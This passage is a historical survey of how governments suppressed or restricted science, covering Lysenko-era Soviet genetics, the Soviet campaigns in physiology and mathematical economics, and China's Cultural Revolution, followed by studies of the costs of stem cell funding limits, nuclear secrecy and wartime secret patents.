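Ivan Pavlov, who studied conditioned reflexes, died in 1936, and his pupils disagreed about how to continue his work. In October 1949 Stalin wrote to Yuri Zhdanov that the most senior of them, Leon Orbeli, was harming Pavlov's teaching. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held a joint session in Moscow from 28 June to 4 July 1950, at which the pupils competed to prove their loyalty to Pavlov. Orbeli lost his posts, and Petr Anokhin lost the directorship of his institute and went to teach in Ryazan. Nikolai Bernshtein, who had shown that the brain corrects the body's movements by feedback, lost his laboratory.

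A new scientific council enforced the line. According to a declassified CIA document on one of its meetings, Konstantin Bykov, the winning physiologist, told colleagues to take Stalin's essay on linguistics as their guide. *Distorções de Pavlov* (Toassa and Guimarães, 2019) dates the period when Pavlov's framework was compulsory, for psychologists as well as physiologists, to 1950–1953. Doctors across the eastern bloc also applied Pavlov's ideas to patients, treating high blood pressure with prolonged sleep for much of the early 1950s.

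Orbeli got a new institute in 1956. In March 1960 Anokhin gave an opening paper at a large Moscow conference on a part of the brainstem that American and Italian researchers had linked to wakefulness in 1949. The official line had been compulsory for about three years, but the field took most of a decade to return to normal.

### Mathematical economics

In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a young Leningrad mathematician, published a booklet on planning production. A plywood trust had asked him how to divide work among its machines. He showed how to find the plan with the greatest output when machine time and materials are limited, a method now called linear programming. His solution gives each scarce resource a value equal to the extra output one more unit would allow. If another hour on a saw would yield three more sheets of plywood, an hour on the saw is worth three sheets. The plan is the best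 possible when no product the factory could make is worth more than the resources it would use.

Planners could have used Kantorovich's work directly, but its values looked like prices set by scarcity, which conflicted with Marx's view that labour creates value. Kantorovich finished a book for economists in 1942, and the state planning agency rejected it. In 1947 the American George Dantzig, working for the air force, independently found a general method for such problems, and American firms were using it by the mid-1950s. Kantorovich's book appeared only in 1959, with support from Vasilii Nemchinov, the statistician who had lost his post for defending genetics in 1948. Kantorovich shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975, but Soviet ministries never made his values the basis of planning. While economists ignored him, he was directing calculations for the Soviet atomic bomb.

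### Mathematics

Mathematicians also came under pressure in 1936, when newspapers and several former pupils attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leader of the Moscow school, for publishing his best work abroad. He kept his membership of the Academy, but his colleagues largely stopped sending papers to foreign journals. Ideologists still made demands on mathematicians in the early 1950s. At a seminar in March 1954 described by Gerovitch, a speaker wanted a survey of mathematics to play down American work. Even Aleksandr Aleksandrov, who separated the content of theories from their philosophy, condemned two Western schools of thought about the foundations of mathematics as idealist.

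Soviet mathematics remained among the strongest in the world. Sergei Novikov won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 1970, and Grigorii Margulis won one in 1978. The government let neither man travel to collect his medal. The worst damage came from discrimination against Jewish applicants to university and, after 1990, from emigration.

### Standing at the end of the Soviet period

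In the Science Citation Index for the 1980s, the Soviet share of the world's papers is much larger in physics and chemistry than in biology or clinical medicine. Scientists abroad cited Soviet papers less than average in most fields. Pendlebury, in *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science*, ranked physics first among Soviet fields and noted that at least four of the eight most-cited living Soviet scientists held or had recently held visiting posts at Western universities. Soviet scientists blamed their system's failings mostly on a lack of equipment and computers.

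This ranking fits the history of suppression only loosely. Biology did badly and physics well, but chemistry also did well despite the campaign of 1951. Lack of equipment would also hurt a biologist more than a theoretical physicist or a mathematician. The figures also favour physics because the American Institute of Physics had the main Soviet physics journals translated in full from 1955, so Western researchers could read and cite them.

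### China in the Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and disrupted every field at once. Universities stopped admitting students, and most scientific journals ceased publication. From about 1970 universities admitted workers, peasants and soldiers recommended by their workplaces, and the national entrance examination returned only in December 1977. Scientists who would have graduated in those years were missing from every field for decades.

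Radicals also attacked relativity. In 1968 a group in the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a campaign against Einstein, and Chen Boda, one of Mao's closest ideologists, took it up. Chen fell from power in 1970, but a group in Shanghai continued the attacks. When the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his colleagues published a paper on the expanding universe in 1972, critics denounced the paper as idealist. The campaign ended with Mao's death in 1976.

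By then China already had nuclear weapons, which depend on relativity and quantum theory. It had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, at the height of the disorder, and launched a satellite in 1970. Premier Zhou Enlai put leading weapons scientists on a list for protection. A secret military project, begun in 1967 to find a malaria drug for North Vietnam's soldiers, led to artemisinin, now a standard treatment. But the protection often failed. A mob beat the missile metallurgist Yao Tongbin to death in June 1968, and the satellite pioneer Zhao Jiuzhang killed himself that October.

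### Why some fields escaped

Gerovitch compares several historians' explanations for the Soviet pattern. Nikolai Krementsov attributes the different fates of physics and biology to their value in the Cold War. Kojevnikov thinks the bomb mattered less than the physicists' "skill—or luck" in playing the party's political games. Paul Josephson regards sudden reversals of fortune as part of an arbitrary system.

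| Field | Military use that officials saw around 1950 | Stalin's documented part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | None | Edited Lysenko's speech | Ban from 1948 |
| Physics | Atomic bomb | None | Conference cancelled |
| Mathematics | Weapons calculations | None | Largely left alone |
| Resonance theory | Little | None | Teaching set back about ten years |
| Physiology | Some, in military medicine | Wrote against Orbeli | Compulsory doctrine, 1950–53 |
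| Linguistics | None | Wrote the deciding article | Soviet doctrine dropped |
| Mathematical economics | None | None | Book held back 17 years |

Krementsov's explanation fits most of the table. Kantorovich is the clearest case for it, because the state welcomed his mathematics in the bomb project but not in economics. Josephson's explanation fits linguistics better. The field's official doctrine, devised by Nikolai Marr, was as anti-Western as Lysenko's, and in June 1950 Stalin abandoned it for the traditional comparative study of languages, which scholars abroad practiced too. Physiology also suggests that Stalin's attention was dangerous to a field whatever its uses.

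Kojevnikov's explanation is hard to test, since one can call any survivor skilful. It does help explain the timing in physics, because the evidence for a decision by Beria or Stalin is thin. Physicists had not always been safe. During the Great Purge the police shot the theorist Matvei Bronshtein and the low-temperature physicist Lev Shubnikov. Both died before the discovery of fission gave officials more reason to value physicists.

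Loren Graham asks why Soviet science succeeded as well as it did, and suggests that money mattered more than freedom. Soviet physicists had a great deal of both money and protection, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Mathematics is some evidence against Graham's view, since it needed little money. Biology in the 1970s supports it, because the biological weapons programme built up genetic engineering quickly under tight secrecy once the state paid for it.

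### The selection problem

If Krementsov is even partly right, the famous cases of suppression are a biased sample. Stalin's government banned genetics when Lysenko promised more wheat sooner, and it ignored Kantorovich when planners saw no use for his work. It spared fields that it expected to produce weapons. The average delay across the suppressed fields therefore reflects fields that officials thought they could do without.

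How long a ban lasts also depends on whether officials think the state needs the field. Soviet officials embraced cybernetics once weapons builders vouched for it, and they expanded molecular genetics in the 1970s partly for its military uses. Bans last longer where the loss is hard to see, as it was in agricultural teaching.

Germany is a partial exception. The Nazi government knew that chemistry and physics mattered in war, and it still expelled about one in seven university scientists in each field. It accepted this loss for the sake of racial policy but spared the fields themselves. Similarly, Kapitza lost his institute in 1946 after quarrelling with Beria over the Soviet bomb project, which continued without him.

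If a government banned a field it knew to be powerful, each year of the ban would do it more harm, its armed forces would ask for exemptions, and rival states would have a stronger reason to continue their research. The ban might therefore collapse early or, if it held, cause a much greater loss than the ban on genetics did. Stalin, Hitler and Mao never gave up a whole field they expected to win them a war, so the delays measured under them are a poor guide to how long such a ban would last or how much the state would lose.

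## Memoirs, institutes and migration: how banned knowledge survived

Stalin's government had spared Soviet physicists, who later sheltered the geneticists it had dismissed. With the physicists' help, genetics had laboratories again within about nine years of the August 1948 session. This was possible because some geneticists had kept working under other names or in secret institutes, staff in Leningrad had preserved Vavilov's seeds, and genetics had continued to advance abroad.

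Much of the evidence about the hidden years comes from memoirs and histories by people who took part. Harper names several who wrote after the state had persecuted them, including Raissa Berg, who lost her laboratory in Novosibirsk after signing a protest letter in 1968. These writers survived, stayed in biology and mostly saw their side win. Students who gave up genetics in 1948 to teach in village schools seldom wrote books about it, so the known examples make survival look more common than it was.

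### Work under other names

Nikolai Dubinin, one of the country's leading fruit-fly geneticists, lost his laboratory in 1948 and spent the next few years studying birds in the forests along the Ural river for the Academy's forestry institute. He kept a salary and his place in the Academy, but he did no genetics. Boris Astaurov, a pupil of Kol'tsov, did better because he could describe his work as embryology with a use in the silk industry. He used heat to make unfertilised silkworm eggs develop.

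Dmitrii Belyaev bred fur animals. His elder brother, also a geneticist, had been shot in the purges. In 1948 Belyaev lost his post as head of a department at a Moscow fur-breeding laboratory. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him for decades, wrote in 1999 that he went on doing genetics in the 1950s under the guise of studying animal physiology. He wanted to know whether selecting animals only for tameness would turn a wild species into something like a dog.

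Simpson (2020) describes in *Fear and Foxes* how Belyaev and Trut bred the tamest foxes from fur farms, then the tamest of their young, and so on for more than 50 generations, while avoiding inbreeding. They bred a second line from the most aggressive foxes. To test whether upbringing explained the difference, they swapped cubs between tame and aggressive mothers, and the cubs grew up to behave like their genetic parents. This is direct evidence against Lysenko's teaching that breeders could change heredity by "retraining" an organism. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* dates the start of the main experiment, in Novosibirsk, to 1959 and notes that the foxes changed so fast in the first ten generations that the founders must already have carried the relevant genes. The disguise had kept Belyaev employed and in touch with the fur farms, but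 the long experiment had to wait for a genetics institute.

### Prison, a closed laboratory and private seminars

Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky moved from Moscow to Berlin in 1925 to set up a genetics laboratory and refused to return during the purges. In 1935 he and two physicists, Karl Zimmer and Max Delbrück, estimated the size of a gene from the X-ray doses that cause mutations. Erwin Schrödinger popularised their work in *What Is Life?* (1944), which drew several physicists into biology.

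Soviet police arrested Timofeeff-Ressovsky in Berlin in 1945 and sent him to a labour camp, where he nearly starved. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who shared a Moscow prison cell with him in 1946, remembered the scientific talks the prisoners gave one another. In 1947 the atomic project took him out of the camp because it needed people who understood how radiation affects living things. Until 1955 he ran a biology department at Sungul, a closed laboratory in the Urals, where some of his Berlin colleagues worked with him. This gave a leading geneticist a laboratory during the worst years of the ban, though he could not teach anyone outside the site. After his release he ran a laboratory in Sverdlovsk and held summer seminars at a lakeside field station, where students learned the genetics their universities left out.

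Other teaching went on in private homes. Aleksei Lyapunov, the mathematician who had defended cybernetics, had two daughters who wanted to become biologists. He invited geneticists, including Dubinin, to teach a circle at his flat, and their teaching convinced him that ending Lysenko's control of biology was the most urgent problem in Soviet science. In February 1956 the physicist Petr Kapitza devoted his well-known Moscow seminar to genetics, with talks by Igor Tamm and Timofeeff-Ressovsky. Home circles could reach dozens of students and a seminar like Kapitza's could reach hundreds, while the agricultural colleges taught Lysenko's doctrine to many thousands.

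### The seeds in Leningrad

Vavilov's collection held roughly 200,000 samples when the German army cut Leningrad off in September 1941. The staff had sent some of it to the Urals and kept the rest in the city. Dmitrii Ivanov, who looked after the rice, starved to death that winter with thousands of packets of it in his care. Accounts of how many of his colleagues died range from nine to nearly thirty.

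Lysenko's followers controlled the institute from 1940, but they had little reason to destroy the seeds, because breeders of every school needed them. Petr Zhukovskii, who had defended genetics at the August session and then recanted, became director in 1951. Luk'ianenko's successful wheat Bezostaya 1 descends partly from an Argentine variety, Klein 33, so Soviet farmers were benefiting from foreign seed collections while genetics was still out of favour. Seeds die in storage, so staff have to resow each sample every few years. The new management had dismissed most of Vavilov's followers, and some knowledge of what the packets contained must have left with them.

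### What the rest of the world kept

Theodosius Dobzhansky left Leningrad for New York in 1927 to work with Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose group had shown that chromosomes carry genes, and never returned. Russian naturalists had taught him to study variation in wild populations, which few of Morgan's colleagues did. His *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) combined the two approaches and became one of the founding books of modern evolutionary biology. In 1946 he translated Lysenko's *Heredity and Its Variability* into English so that his colleagues could judge it. One reviewer, whom Borinskaya and colleagues quote, found in it "a mixture of logical and illogical methods and procedures".

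The American geneticist Hermann Muller carried knowledge between the United States and the Soviet Union. He had been an assistant to Morgan before teaching at the University of Texas in the 1920s (Bulatova, 2019, *Revisiting history*). In 1922 he brought fruit-fly stocks to Moscow, and Chetverikov's group began its work with them. Muller discovered that X-rays cause mutations, lost his position in Texas for supporting student activists, and joined Timofeeff-Ressovsky in Berlin in 1932. When Hitler took power the next year, Muller accepted an invitation from Vavilov and started several mutation research groups in the Soviet Union.

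In 1936 Muller wrote to Stalin and enclosed his book *Out of the Night*, part of which proposed a socialist form of eugenics. Stalin had it translated and was appalled. The letter probably harmed human genetics, which the state closed down within months. Harper thinks this mistake set off the destruction of Russian genetics as a whole, but that gives one letter too much weight, since Lysenko had been attacking geneticists for years. Vavilov helped Muller leave by way of the Spanish Civil War. In July 1948, as president of the international genetics congress in Stockholm, Muller told his audience that opposing Lysenkoism was one of their main tasks.

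His speech had little effect compared with ordinary research. While Soviet biologists were studying Lysenko, other scientists established that genes are made of DNA, worked out its structure and counted the human chromosomes correctly. Ordinary research also continued in parts of the Soviet bloc. In East Germany, Hans Stubbe, who directed a large institute for crop plants at Gatersleben, repeated Lysenko's grafting experiments, reported that they failed, and remained its director. When Soviet geneticists could work openly again, they could therefore read about the advances they had missed instead of having to rediscover them.

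### How physicists reopened the field

The danger of radiation gave physicists a reason to demand genetics research. Ichikawa's *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* traces the debate through the minutes of the Presidium, the governing board of the Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and fallout from an American test at Bikini in 1954 made radiation damage an international issue. In August 1955 the Soviet delegation to a United Nations conference in Geneva impressed other countries with its nuclear power station but came home aware that Soviet research groups were tiny by American and British standards.

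In October 1955 a letter that Lyapunov had helped to organise went to the party's Presidium, calling for a return to normal biology. It became known as the "letter of three hundred"; Ichikawa counts 297 signatures, and other historians slightly more. Physicists sent a separate letter in support. *Pravda* was the first newspaper to print the main letter, in 1989. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in April 1956, but the letter was not the only possible cause. Valery Soyfer attributes Lysenko's loss of authority mainly to the disastrous results of 1954 trials of a fertiliser mixture he had recommended.

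Genetics laboratories then opened where Lysenko had least influence. In June 1956 the Academy approved a laboratory of radiation genetics in its Institute of Biophysics, headed by Dubinin. In 1957 the chemist Nikolai Semenov, a new Nobel laureate, gave a department in his Institute of Chemical Physics to Joseph Rapoport, who had refused to recant after the August session. Sos Alikhanian moved to Kurchatov's atomic energy institute in 1958.

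The physicists also put direct pressure on the Academy. In October 1956 Tamm, Kapitza and three others proposed postponing the election of its president because the only candidate, the chemist Aleksandr Nesmeianov, had not yet created a genetics institute for Dubinin. The Presidium rejected the proposal. The following March Kapitza told the Presidium that "the future war would be decided by biologists", since only they could say what a nuclear war would do to its survivors. The Presidium voted that day to create a large institute of radiation biology, and founded it in April 1957 under Vladimir Engel'gardt. A year later the institute had still not started work because it lacked space.

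### Dubinin's institute in Novosibirsk

On 21 June 1957 the Academy decided to set up a Siberian branch near Novosibirsk. The plans included an Institute of Cytology and Genetics, with Dubinin as director and freedom to choose staff and research topics. The Academy had drafted a plan for a similar institute in May 1946 but dropped it after Stalin sided with Lysenko. At the beginning of 1958 the new institute had 101 staff in 400 square metres. The mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who led the Siberian branch, planned for it to have more than 400 people in 5,000 square metres.

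Radiation was the official justification for the institute, but Dubinin wanted to restore all of genetics. By December 1958 the institute had 23 laboratories, working on subjects from nucleic acids and population genetics to cancer and livestock, and only two had "radiation" in their names.

Lysenko understood where the protection came from, and in April 1957, when Khrushchev was again supporting him, he wrote to Nesmeianov to demand that all genetic work with radiation come under his own institute. In January 1959 the Central Committee sent a commission to Novosibirsk that included Lysenko's deputy, Nikolai Nuzhdin, and an ally, Mikhail Ol'shanskii. According to the stenographic record, they complained that the institute there represented only one school of biology and wanted a place for theirs as well, although Lysenko had spent a decade denying a place to anyone else.

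Lavrent'ev replied that he would need more space before he could take in people with other views. When Ol'shanskii called the institute's direction "methodologically incorrect", Lavrent'ev asked whether there might be more than one way to get more sugar from sugar beet. Ol'shanskii conceded that he did not reject any useful method. Dubinin then thanked another member of the commission for not wanting to close the institute, and the meeting ended with a promise to review the research plans.

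Khrushchev attacked Dubinin by name at a Central Committee meeting in June 1959. He visited Novosibirsk that autumn and insisted on a new director. Dubinin lost the post, but the state left the institute and its fox farm in place under Belyaev, who was director until his death in 1985.

Historians explain this survival differently. Gerovitch stresses a broad movement of scientists, centred on Lyapunov, who wanted to free Soviet science from Stalinist controls. Ichikawa thinks nuclear weapons mattered more. In his view, Lysenko's allies knew how much weight radiation research carried with the leadership, so they asked to share the institute rather than demand its closure. The minutes support his account of how the physicists argued, but physicists who wanted to help geneticists for other reasons would also have cited nuclear weapons, because that argument worked. Distance and administrative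 backing also helped. Lavrent'ev answered a hostile letter that had reached *Pravda* by saying that the Academy had recommended the institute and the government had approved it.

Protection had limits even then. In February 1963 the Academy met for four hours to adopt a new plan for biology with 135 research topics, many based on Lysenko's methods, and neither Kapitza nor Dubinin spoke.

### What did not survive

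Human genetics lost the most. Harper explains that the Soviet lead in the 1930s consisted of two techniques. Researchers put cells in a weak salt solution, which makes them swell and spreads their chromosomes apart, and they stimulated blood cells to divide, so that they did not need to take marrow or testis tissue. Solomon Levit's Moscow institute published four volumes of reports and sent papers to Western journals, but Western laboratories later largely worked out the same techniques independently. Printed papers preserved the institute's results better than its skills, because after 1937 nobody could visit the laboratory to learn them. The Soviet Union did not open another institute of medical genetics until 1969.

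New equipment was also scarce. In December 1957 the biophysicist Gleb Frank told the Presidium that journals around the world had published about 1,000 studies using the electron microscope, and that Soviet scientists had published fewer than ten. Aleksandr Topchiev reported that inspectors had closed many radioactive isotope laboratories for lack of protective clothing. These shortages had several causes, including that biologists who denied the existence of genes had little use for instruments that could show gene structure.

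Once contacts resumed, geneticists could ask foreign colleagues for common strains of the mutant flies that officials had destroyed in 1948, but they could not replace strains that had existed only in Moscow or Leningrad.

The loss of trained people was the hardest to repair. The scientists who restarted Soviet genetics in 1957 had all trained before the war. Rapoport was 45 that year, Dubinin 50 and Timofeeff-Ressovsky 57. They had few successors in their twenties, since most students who entered university between 1948 and the mid-1950s had learned no genetics there. If the ban had lasted another 15 or 20 years, most of these men would have been dead or retired, and the Soviet Union would have had to send students abroad to learn the subject or bring in foreign teachers.

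### Measuring what contact is worth

The history of genetics shows that foreign science helped, but not how much. Economists have tried to measure the value of contact with foreign science by studying times when politics cut it off or restored it. None of these cases involved a ban on a field's ideas.

The boycott that began in the First World War is the best-studied interruption of scientific exchange. Iaria and colleagues used library stamps to measure how long journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 in the early 1920s. Allied scientists kept Germans out of most international conferences, and no German mathematician attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924. The boycott formally ended in June 1926.

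The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. If scientists had been leaving out enemy papers on purpose, citations to the enemy's pre-war papers would have fallen just as much. Iaria and colleagues found that they did not, so scientists had probably not seen the new work.

To estimate the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on different sources. American biochemists had relied on leading research from enemy countries, mostly Germany, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers a year than the comparison with biologists would predict. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent, and the most productive scientists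 were harmed most. The war also disrupted science in other ways, but the results held after allowing for separate trends in each field and each camp, and scientists who depended on foreign work were no more likely to die in the war. The fall in American output also shows that a boycott harms the countries that impose it.

Soviet mathematics is the reverse case, a strong field that spent decades in partial isolation and then opened suddenly. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, show how far Soviet and American research had diverged. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. Censors opened letters sent abroad, and mathematicians needed permission to publish in other countries. After the mathematician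 Victor Kac defected in 1977, he and his former adviser in Moscow had to publish their joint work under the Italian names Gatti and Viniberghi.

After 1990, 1,051 of about 12,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. American citations to Soviet papers written before 1990 rose to 40 per cent above their earlier trend. Many of those papers had long been available in English, but Americans had often not read them. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that a Soviet visitor had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

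Most American mathematicians in the same fields did not benefit. Borjas and Doran scored how closely each American's earlier work matched Soviet specialities. Going from no match to a complete one lowered output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, about a third of the average American's output in that period. That comparison is extreme, since the highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63 out of 1. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss. Because the number of university posts and journal pages was fixed, restored contact partly changed who did the mathematics and added little to the total.

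*Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli 2012) tested whether American scientists cited Soviet scientists' earlier work more after those scientists moved to the United States. It matched 1,224 papers that emigrants had published in the Soviet Union between 1980 and 1990 with 1,224 from the same period by scientists who did not move to the United States. The authors in each pair were the same age and worked in the same field, and their papers had similar earlier records of American citations. After the move, the emigrant's paper gained about 0.03 more American citations a year than its match, and the advantage faded after a few years. This gain is small, but it is perhaps a quarter of the papers' previous yearly rate, since they had averaged only 1.3 American citations in nearly 11 years. The gain came mainly in the life sciences and chemistry. It was close to zero in physics, possibly because Russian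 physicists got internet access early, and may have been negative in mathematics.

In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin used data on about 800,000 translations to compare translation into the languages of communist countries and of western Europe before and after communism collapsed. Translations from Western languages into those of the communist countries rose about fivefold and reached Western levels, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two-thirds. The rise was largest in the Soviet satellites and smallest in the former Soviet republics outside the Baltic. Translations show what publishers expected people to buy, but not whether laboratories learned anything from the books.

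Together, these studies suggest that cutting contact does more harm than reopening it repairs, at least within ten or fifteen years. This reading is tentative because the studies measure different things in different fields. By the time contact returns, some of the isolated work is out of date, and other researchers have repeated some of it.

### Protectors and foreign science

Soviet genetics needed both protectors at home and free science abroad, which played different roles. Protectors largely determined when the field could restart. Genetics got laboratories in 1956–57, eight years before Lysenko fell, because Kurchatov, Semenov and Lavrent'ev had influence with the leadership and ran their own institutes. Medical genetics had no comparable patron and waited until 1969. Protectors could do little for teaching, because universities and agricultural colleges answered to ministries where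 Lysenko's allies still held posts. Protectors also needed the state to want something from them. Kapitza would probably have had no equally effective argument to make to the Presidium if hydrogen bombs had not made radiation damage a military question.

The knowledge available when a ban ended depended on research done abroad. Dubinin could plan a laboratory of nucleic acids in 1958 because British and American researchers had found out during the ban what nucleic acids do. If the Soviet Union had had only what its own geneticists remembered, it would have resumed the science of the 1930s. In every case that historians and economists have studied, other countries kept working in the field, so nobody knows how long a science would take to recover if every country able to pursue it stopped at once.

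## Studies of deliberate restrictions: stem cells, secrecy and voluntary restraint

Democratic governments, and sometimes scientists themselves, have limited research because they expected it to cause harm. The international agreements that some researchers now propose for AI, as in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), are closer in aim to these limits than to Stalin's ban on genetics. The limits were also far milder than the ban, and most left scientists some way to continue, such as private money, a laboratory abroad or a government contract.

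### Stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Researchers had to destroy an embryo to get them. Congress had forbidden federal funding of such work in 1995, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, Geron. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on existing stem cell lines but not new ones. He put no limit on private or state money. This was the first federal funding for the field, but many American scientists saw the decision as a restriction because the previous administration had planned more generous rules.

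Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by comparing the field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that American researchers had also established in 1998. They counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and those that cited 51 on RNA interference, separating American authors from foreign ones. Suppose, for illustration, that American and foreign laboratories each produced 100 papers a year per field before 2001. If foreign laboratories later produce 200 in each field, while Americans produce 200 on RNA interference and 120 on stem cells, the American shortfall in stem-cell papers is 40 per cent.

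The actual shortfall averaged 41 per cent over 2002–07. It was nearly 59 per cent in 2002–03 and 29 per cent in 2004–07, though Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a shortfall in 2007. If expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls from 2001 on would add up to nearly three years' worth of papers. But the delay in 2007 was close to zero, even though Bush's policy stayed in force until March 2009.

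The 2001 figure is harder to explain. American output was already 51 per cent short that year, although Bush announced his policy in August and a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the grant applications that its predecessor had invited. But the election was settled only in December 2000, which left little time for that uncertainty to affect publications in 2001, so part of the shortfall may be unrelated to policy.

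The choice of comparison also matters. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with other stem cells, such as those from adults or mice, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002–03. This comparison may understate the shortfall, because many laboratories used both kinds of cell and limits on embryonic cells may have held back work on the others. Furman and colleagues distrust the result because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds. But switching would have raised American output on other stem cells and made the shortfall look larger.

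The recovery came from scientists who could find other money or partners. The 25 leading American universities fell about a third short on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions fell 46 per cent short and had not fully recovered by 2007. The stem cell institute that Harvard founded in 2004 had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. State funding began later, when New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005.

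Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans wrote or co-wrote 34 per cent of them, the same share as for papers on RNA interference. This conflicts less with the findings of Furman and colleagues than it seems to, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the five years after Thomson's. The count therefore mostly reflects later years, when Furman and colleagues also found a recovery. Vakili and colleagues accept that the policy reduced American work on creating new cell lines, which it was aimed at, but that work made up less than a tenth of the field.

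They also found that stricter countries lost much more. Germany, Japan, France, Italy and six smaller producers, most of which made some of the research illegal, wrote 25 per cent of the world's papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic stem cells. Donations can replace missing grants, but scientists still can't legally do banned experiments. Even so, a Japanese researcher, Shinya Yamanaka, found a way to avoid using embryos. In 2006 he turned skin cells from mice into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. A country can therefore regain a capability through permitted research even if it still publishes few papers on the restricted kind.

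### Information born secret

The American government went further with nuclear physics, controlling the knowledge as well as the money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to produce power. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision, and is therefore called "born secret" or "born classified". The rule also covers private citizens. An inventor may legally work out something about bomb design at home, but may not tell anyone who lacks a clearance.

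An early draft of the Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but Congress could not find a workable way to separate the two. Private parties mostly complied. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

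American secrecy did not keep the bomb from other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project, and Britain followed in 1952, although the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut it off from American data. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together, and Pakistan obtained the designs through a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor. In the United States, the Act made it hard for companies to design power reactors. Congress loosened it in 1954 to give industry and friendly countries more access, and told the Atomic Energy Commission to release any data that posed no "undue risk".

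The US government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and wrote an article about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March, fearing that wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a government laboratory then wrote to a senator, pointing out published sources that already revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that contained the same secret. *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

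A reviewer asks in Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. To some extent it must have, because officials confirmed by suing that Morland was broadly right. Warren's order blocking publication held for about six months, until people who disagreed with it published the same information elsewhere. The damage was probably small, since a country must be able to build an atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb.

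### Secret patents

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to suspend applicants' patents and order them to keep their inventions secret. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 such orders, one for roughly every 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. An inventor who applied in 1940 might therefore have had to keep quiet for five years, compared with only a few months for one who applied in 1945.

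Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the effect. Because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, he tested whether the gap between secret and open patents in the same field and year depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Among firms that did no research for the government, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than secret patents from 1940, relative to open ones. The gap was clearest in citations from patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Inventors eventually took up the hidden ideas, but a first round of improvements was missing. Gross found no such effect for firms with government research contracts, which could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

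Firms changed direction for much longer. The larger the share of a firm's wartime patents that officials made secret in a technical area, the less likely it was to patent in that area again, even in the late 1950s. Small firms and firms without government contracts reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. Secrecy also delayed commercial use. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appear in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, though the difference had disappeared by 1949.

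The secrecy worked, at least in print. New technical words from secret patents became more common than other new words, in books and in other patents, only from 1945. Word counts can't show whether foreign spies learned of the inventions. The citation figures also have a gap, because American patents listed earlier inventions only from 1947.

Ideas therefore caught up within a few years of the orders ending, but the effect on firms' choices of what to work on lasted at least 15 years. German universities similarly recovered sooner from the bombing of their buildings than from the dismissal of their professors. A permanent law replaced the wartime orders in 1951, and officials have used it more sparingly, issuing 1,171 new orders from 2005 to 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. But old orders can stay in force for decades, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792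 in force in 2018.

### Cryptography

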